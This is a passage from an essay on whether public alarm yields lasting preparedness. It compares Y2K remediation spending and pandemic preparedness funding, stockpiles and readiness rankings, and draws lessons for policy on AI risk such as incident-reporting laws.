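His other evidence comes from 1999. A leading consultancy expected 35% of all failures to happen that year, because many accounting systems deal with future dates, but no critical system failed. He reasoned that the failures still to come would number about twice those in 1999, so there would be no critical ones. This reasoning is too simple, since many companies had already repaired their most important systems by then. But some of the organisations that started their 2000 financial year early had prepared badly, and they had no critical failures either.

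Quiggin recommends a policy of "fix on failure" for most systems, with advance repairs only for a few critical ones. More than 70% of American companies had date problems before 2000 and fixed nearly all of them without the public noticing. But this policy depends on someone noticing the failure. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months in early 2000 and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

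People who had spent the money pointed out that private companies had spent heavily too. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the problem, argued that boards of directors would never have permitted waste on that scale (Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000)). Quiggin has a good answer, which is that managers risked blame and a lawsuit if they skipped the repairs and something broke, but could call the quiet result a success if they spent too much. Lawsuits are less of a threat in Italy than in English-speaking countries, which may be partly why Italians worried less.

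Some of the money also bought lasting improvements. Companies listed the computers they owned, replaced old systems and made senior managers responsible for them. Since they would have bought some of the new equipment later anyway, the true cost was lower than $100 billion. Even so, much of the spending was probably unnecessary, because worry led companies to make important repairs on time but gave them no reason to stop there.

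The year 2000 problem was also unusually easy to prepare for. Everybody knew the date, programmers understood the fault, and they could remove it completely. Preparing for AI has none of these advantages, so worry might not lead to the right preparations even if it raised the money for them.

#### Pandemic plans

Pandemics are a closer comparison, because nobody knows when the next one will come or which virus will cause it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By 2020 this had fallen to about $675 million, before allowing for inflation. During the flu pandemic of 2009, the government distributed about 85 million high-grade masks from the national stockpile and never replaced most of them. Roughly 12 million were left when Covid-19 arrived.

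The same thing has begun to happen since Covid-19, and neglect is not the only cause. Fear of vaccines can also undo preparations that were funded because people feared a virus. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are the fastest kind to design for a new virus. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had long campaigned against vaccines.

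It is also hard to tell whether a country is prepared. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by readiness for an epidemic. The United States came first and Britain second, while New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th. By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed more than 1,000 people per million in both the United States and Britain, about five per million in New Zealand and fewer still in Vietnam. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* of 177 countries found no meaningful link between such rankings and infection rates, but it did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

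The rankings may still have had some value. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for uncounted deaths and the age of each population, and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, though the United States was still an exception. The index measured resources such as laboratories and plans, which a government can have and still use badly. A count of cyber drills and trained officials could be just as misleading about readiness for AI.

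Preparation can outlast the scare that prompted it, as it did in South Korea. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a disease related to Covid-19, killed 38 people there, partly because the country was slow to test for it. The government then changed the law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 confirmed cases. Keeping that power for five years cost almost nothing, whereas keeping a stockpile of masks means paying for new ones whenever the old ones expire. If AI follows the same pattern, laws that require developers to report incidents should survive a loss of public interest better than grants for cyber defence.
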